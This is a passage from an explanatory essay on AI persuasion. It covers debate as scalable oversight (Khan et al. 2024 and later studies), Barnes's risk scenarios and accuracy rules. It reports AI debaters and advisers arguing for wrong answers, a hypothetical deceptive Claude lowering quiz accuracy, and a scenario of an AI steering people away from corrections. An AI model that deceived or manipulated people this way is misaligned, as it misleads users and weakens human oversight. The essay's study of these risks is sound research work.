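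In the two-curve model, a weapon is asymmetric if the curve for true claims lies above the curve for false ones. Alexander claimed this asymmetry only for arguments between two people who respect each other, have both chosen to talk, stick to the subject, have no audience to impress and accept that they might be wrong. Even then, he expected progress to be very slow.

A conversation with a persuasive chatbot meets some of these conditions, because two parties discuss one subject without an audience. But a chatbot instructed to win is not looking for the truth together with the person. The conspiracy experiments suggest that the rules matter more than the conversational format, since debunking gained a clear lead only when GPT-4o had to be accurate.

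Beth Barnes is more pessimistic about competition between persuaders in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She describes ideologies as already competing for followers, where those that spread aggressively and keep their members tend to grow, though truth and chance also have some influence. She expects highly persuasive AI to help ideologies keep their members and pass on their beliefs intact, which would give truth less influence over which ones succeed.

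She also thinks people might respond by avoiding other views. Parents who feared that another group's AI would manipulate their children could allow them only material that matched the parents' own beliefs. In the extreme, society would split into groups that no longer listened to one another. This would limit persuasion very effectively, but it would shut out true claims along with false ones.

In Barnes's worst case, distrust also fails to protect people. She imagines an AI that half of people come to trust over their other sources for the next few days, even though they know it may be lying. An AI with that much influence could tell people which corrections to ignore. Barnes gave a 15% chance that such a system would be possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, though she called her estimates "very made-up numbers".

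### The 2024 debate experiment

The best-known evidence that competition can favour the truth comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which studied debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the AI debaters could read.

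In debates, two copies of the same model argued for different answers over three rounds. In "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model. The models could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. Both formats had the same 900-word limit, so debate did not gain by giving judges more to read.

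| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write several arguments and choosing the one that a second model predicted the judge would prefer. Judgements became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. In debates, the added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. Without an opponent, it mainly helped advisers arguing for wrong answers.

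Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary post-training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so selecting for persuasion helped more when they defended wrong ones. In a debate, an honest opponent can quote the passage that a misleading argument leaves out. In the two-curve model, the opponent's rebuttals lower the curve for false claims.

The finding that more skilled debaters make judges more accurate comes from AI judges, mostly GPT-4-Turbo. The human judges evaluated only one highly optimised model, so their results show that debate beat a single adviser but not what happens as debaters improve. These judges were also trained, and the researchers had selected them partly for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well.

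The verified quotations probably mattered a great deal. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. Few political or medical arguments have a single agreed text and software that checks every quotation. The debaters also differed from the judges only in having read the story, while a future AI might use reasoning its judges could not follow.

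### What debate studies have found since

The models in that experiment are now several generations old, and later studies have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate between AI systems to 57.6% afterwards, but weaker AI judges did not benefit in the same way. The paper also reports that the humans' improvement carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test gave no evidence that this rise was more than chance.

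Those results suggest that the quality of the judge matters, and other work supports this. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that 2022 experiments with human debaters, which used questions from the same collection as Khan and colleagues, often found no benefit from debate. The paper argues that adversarial persuasion demands too much of judges, and proposes that the AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a few simple points that a judge can check. This is closer to the joint search for truth that Alexander had in mind.

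*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate as a source of feedback for training AI. But it also describes a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared ways of supervising AI in four games, using chess-style ratings to measure how much stronger the supervised system was than its supervisor. Debate worked best for a given gap in strength, though every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

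Debate can therefore favour the truth, but greater skill on both sides does not guarantee that it will. The judge must be able to follow the argument and check the evidence, and the most persuasive systems may be the hardest to follow. None of these studies tested debates about political claims that the judges already cared about.

### Unequal access

Debate experiments usually give both sides the same model, but outside the laboratory one side may have a much better one. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns, lobbyists or charities with the most capable AI could defeat rivals who have stronger cases or more talented human advocates. In their own contest, an elite debater would have needed a case about 1.5 times as persuasive to match the AI.

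The quiz gives another illustration. Suppose an honest human and a deceptive Claude both advised the same person, and their pushes simply added up. The log-odds of a correct answer would be:

*0.86 + 0.41 − 0.65 = 0.62*

Accuracy would fall from 70% to about 65%. If Claude were honest and the human deceptive, accuracy would rise to about 77%. Nobody in the quiz heard from both sides, and a good rebuttal could change either figure. But the calculation shows how the side with the better persuader could win even when it is wrong.

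A shared ceiling on persuasion would remove the truth's advantage between equally skilled persuaders, but it would protect the truth from a much more skilled liar. Suppose an honest persuader has a skill of 20 and a deceptive one has a skill of 60. With no ceiling, the honest one moves people 30 pp and the deceptive one moves them 60 pp, so the deceptive one wins by 30 pp. With a shared ceiling of 30 pp, they tie.

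### Limits on the persuader

Society could also limit persuaders instead of relying on their audience. One option is to restrict how much and how fast they write. These restrictions eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters. Such a rule would reduce the gap between rich and poor campaigns, but it would apply to honest and dishonest persuaders alike.

A speed limit on persuasion could protect true claims or weaken their advantage, depending on how close persuaders were to a ceiling. If true and false claims shared a ceiling of 30 percentage points, reducing everyone's skill from 30 to 20 would restore a 10-point advantage for true claims, but reducing it from 20 to 10 would halve that advantage to 5 points. No experiment appears to have tested a speed limit on true and false claims separately.

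Accuracy rules target false claims more directly. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate as well as persuasive, the average accuracy score of its claims for conspiracy theories rose from 67.5 to 85.6 out of 100, while the score of its claims against them rose only from 87.0 to 89.9. GPT-4o therefore had little to change when arguing against conspiracy theories, and lost little persuasive effect when doing so. Of the limits researchers have tested on persuaders, this one most clearly widens the advantage of true claims.

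Costello and colleagues describe the instruction as a proof of concept, because anyone determined to mislead people could leave it out of the prompt. Developers would have to build the limit into the model, as OpenAI seems to have done to a large extent with GPT-5.2. Even then, people who run open models on their own computers could retrain them to remove it.

*Risks from AI persuasion* suggests several other measures. Developers could prohibit manipulative uses, train models to be truthful and well calibrated, and avoid training them on simple customer feedback, which rewards telling people what they want to hear. People could also use AI to filter out manipulative content. A filter that pointed out what a persuader had omitted would do some of what the honest opponent does in a debate, though its users would have to trust whoever built it.

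Barnes also warns that even careful attempts to make AI truthful could lock in the biases and assumptions of the people who make them. An accuracy rule needs someone, or some system, to decide what is accurate. If an early report of a drug's side effects contradicted the medical consensus, a strict rule could stop an AI from defending the report even if the report was right.
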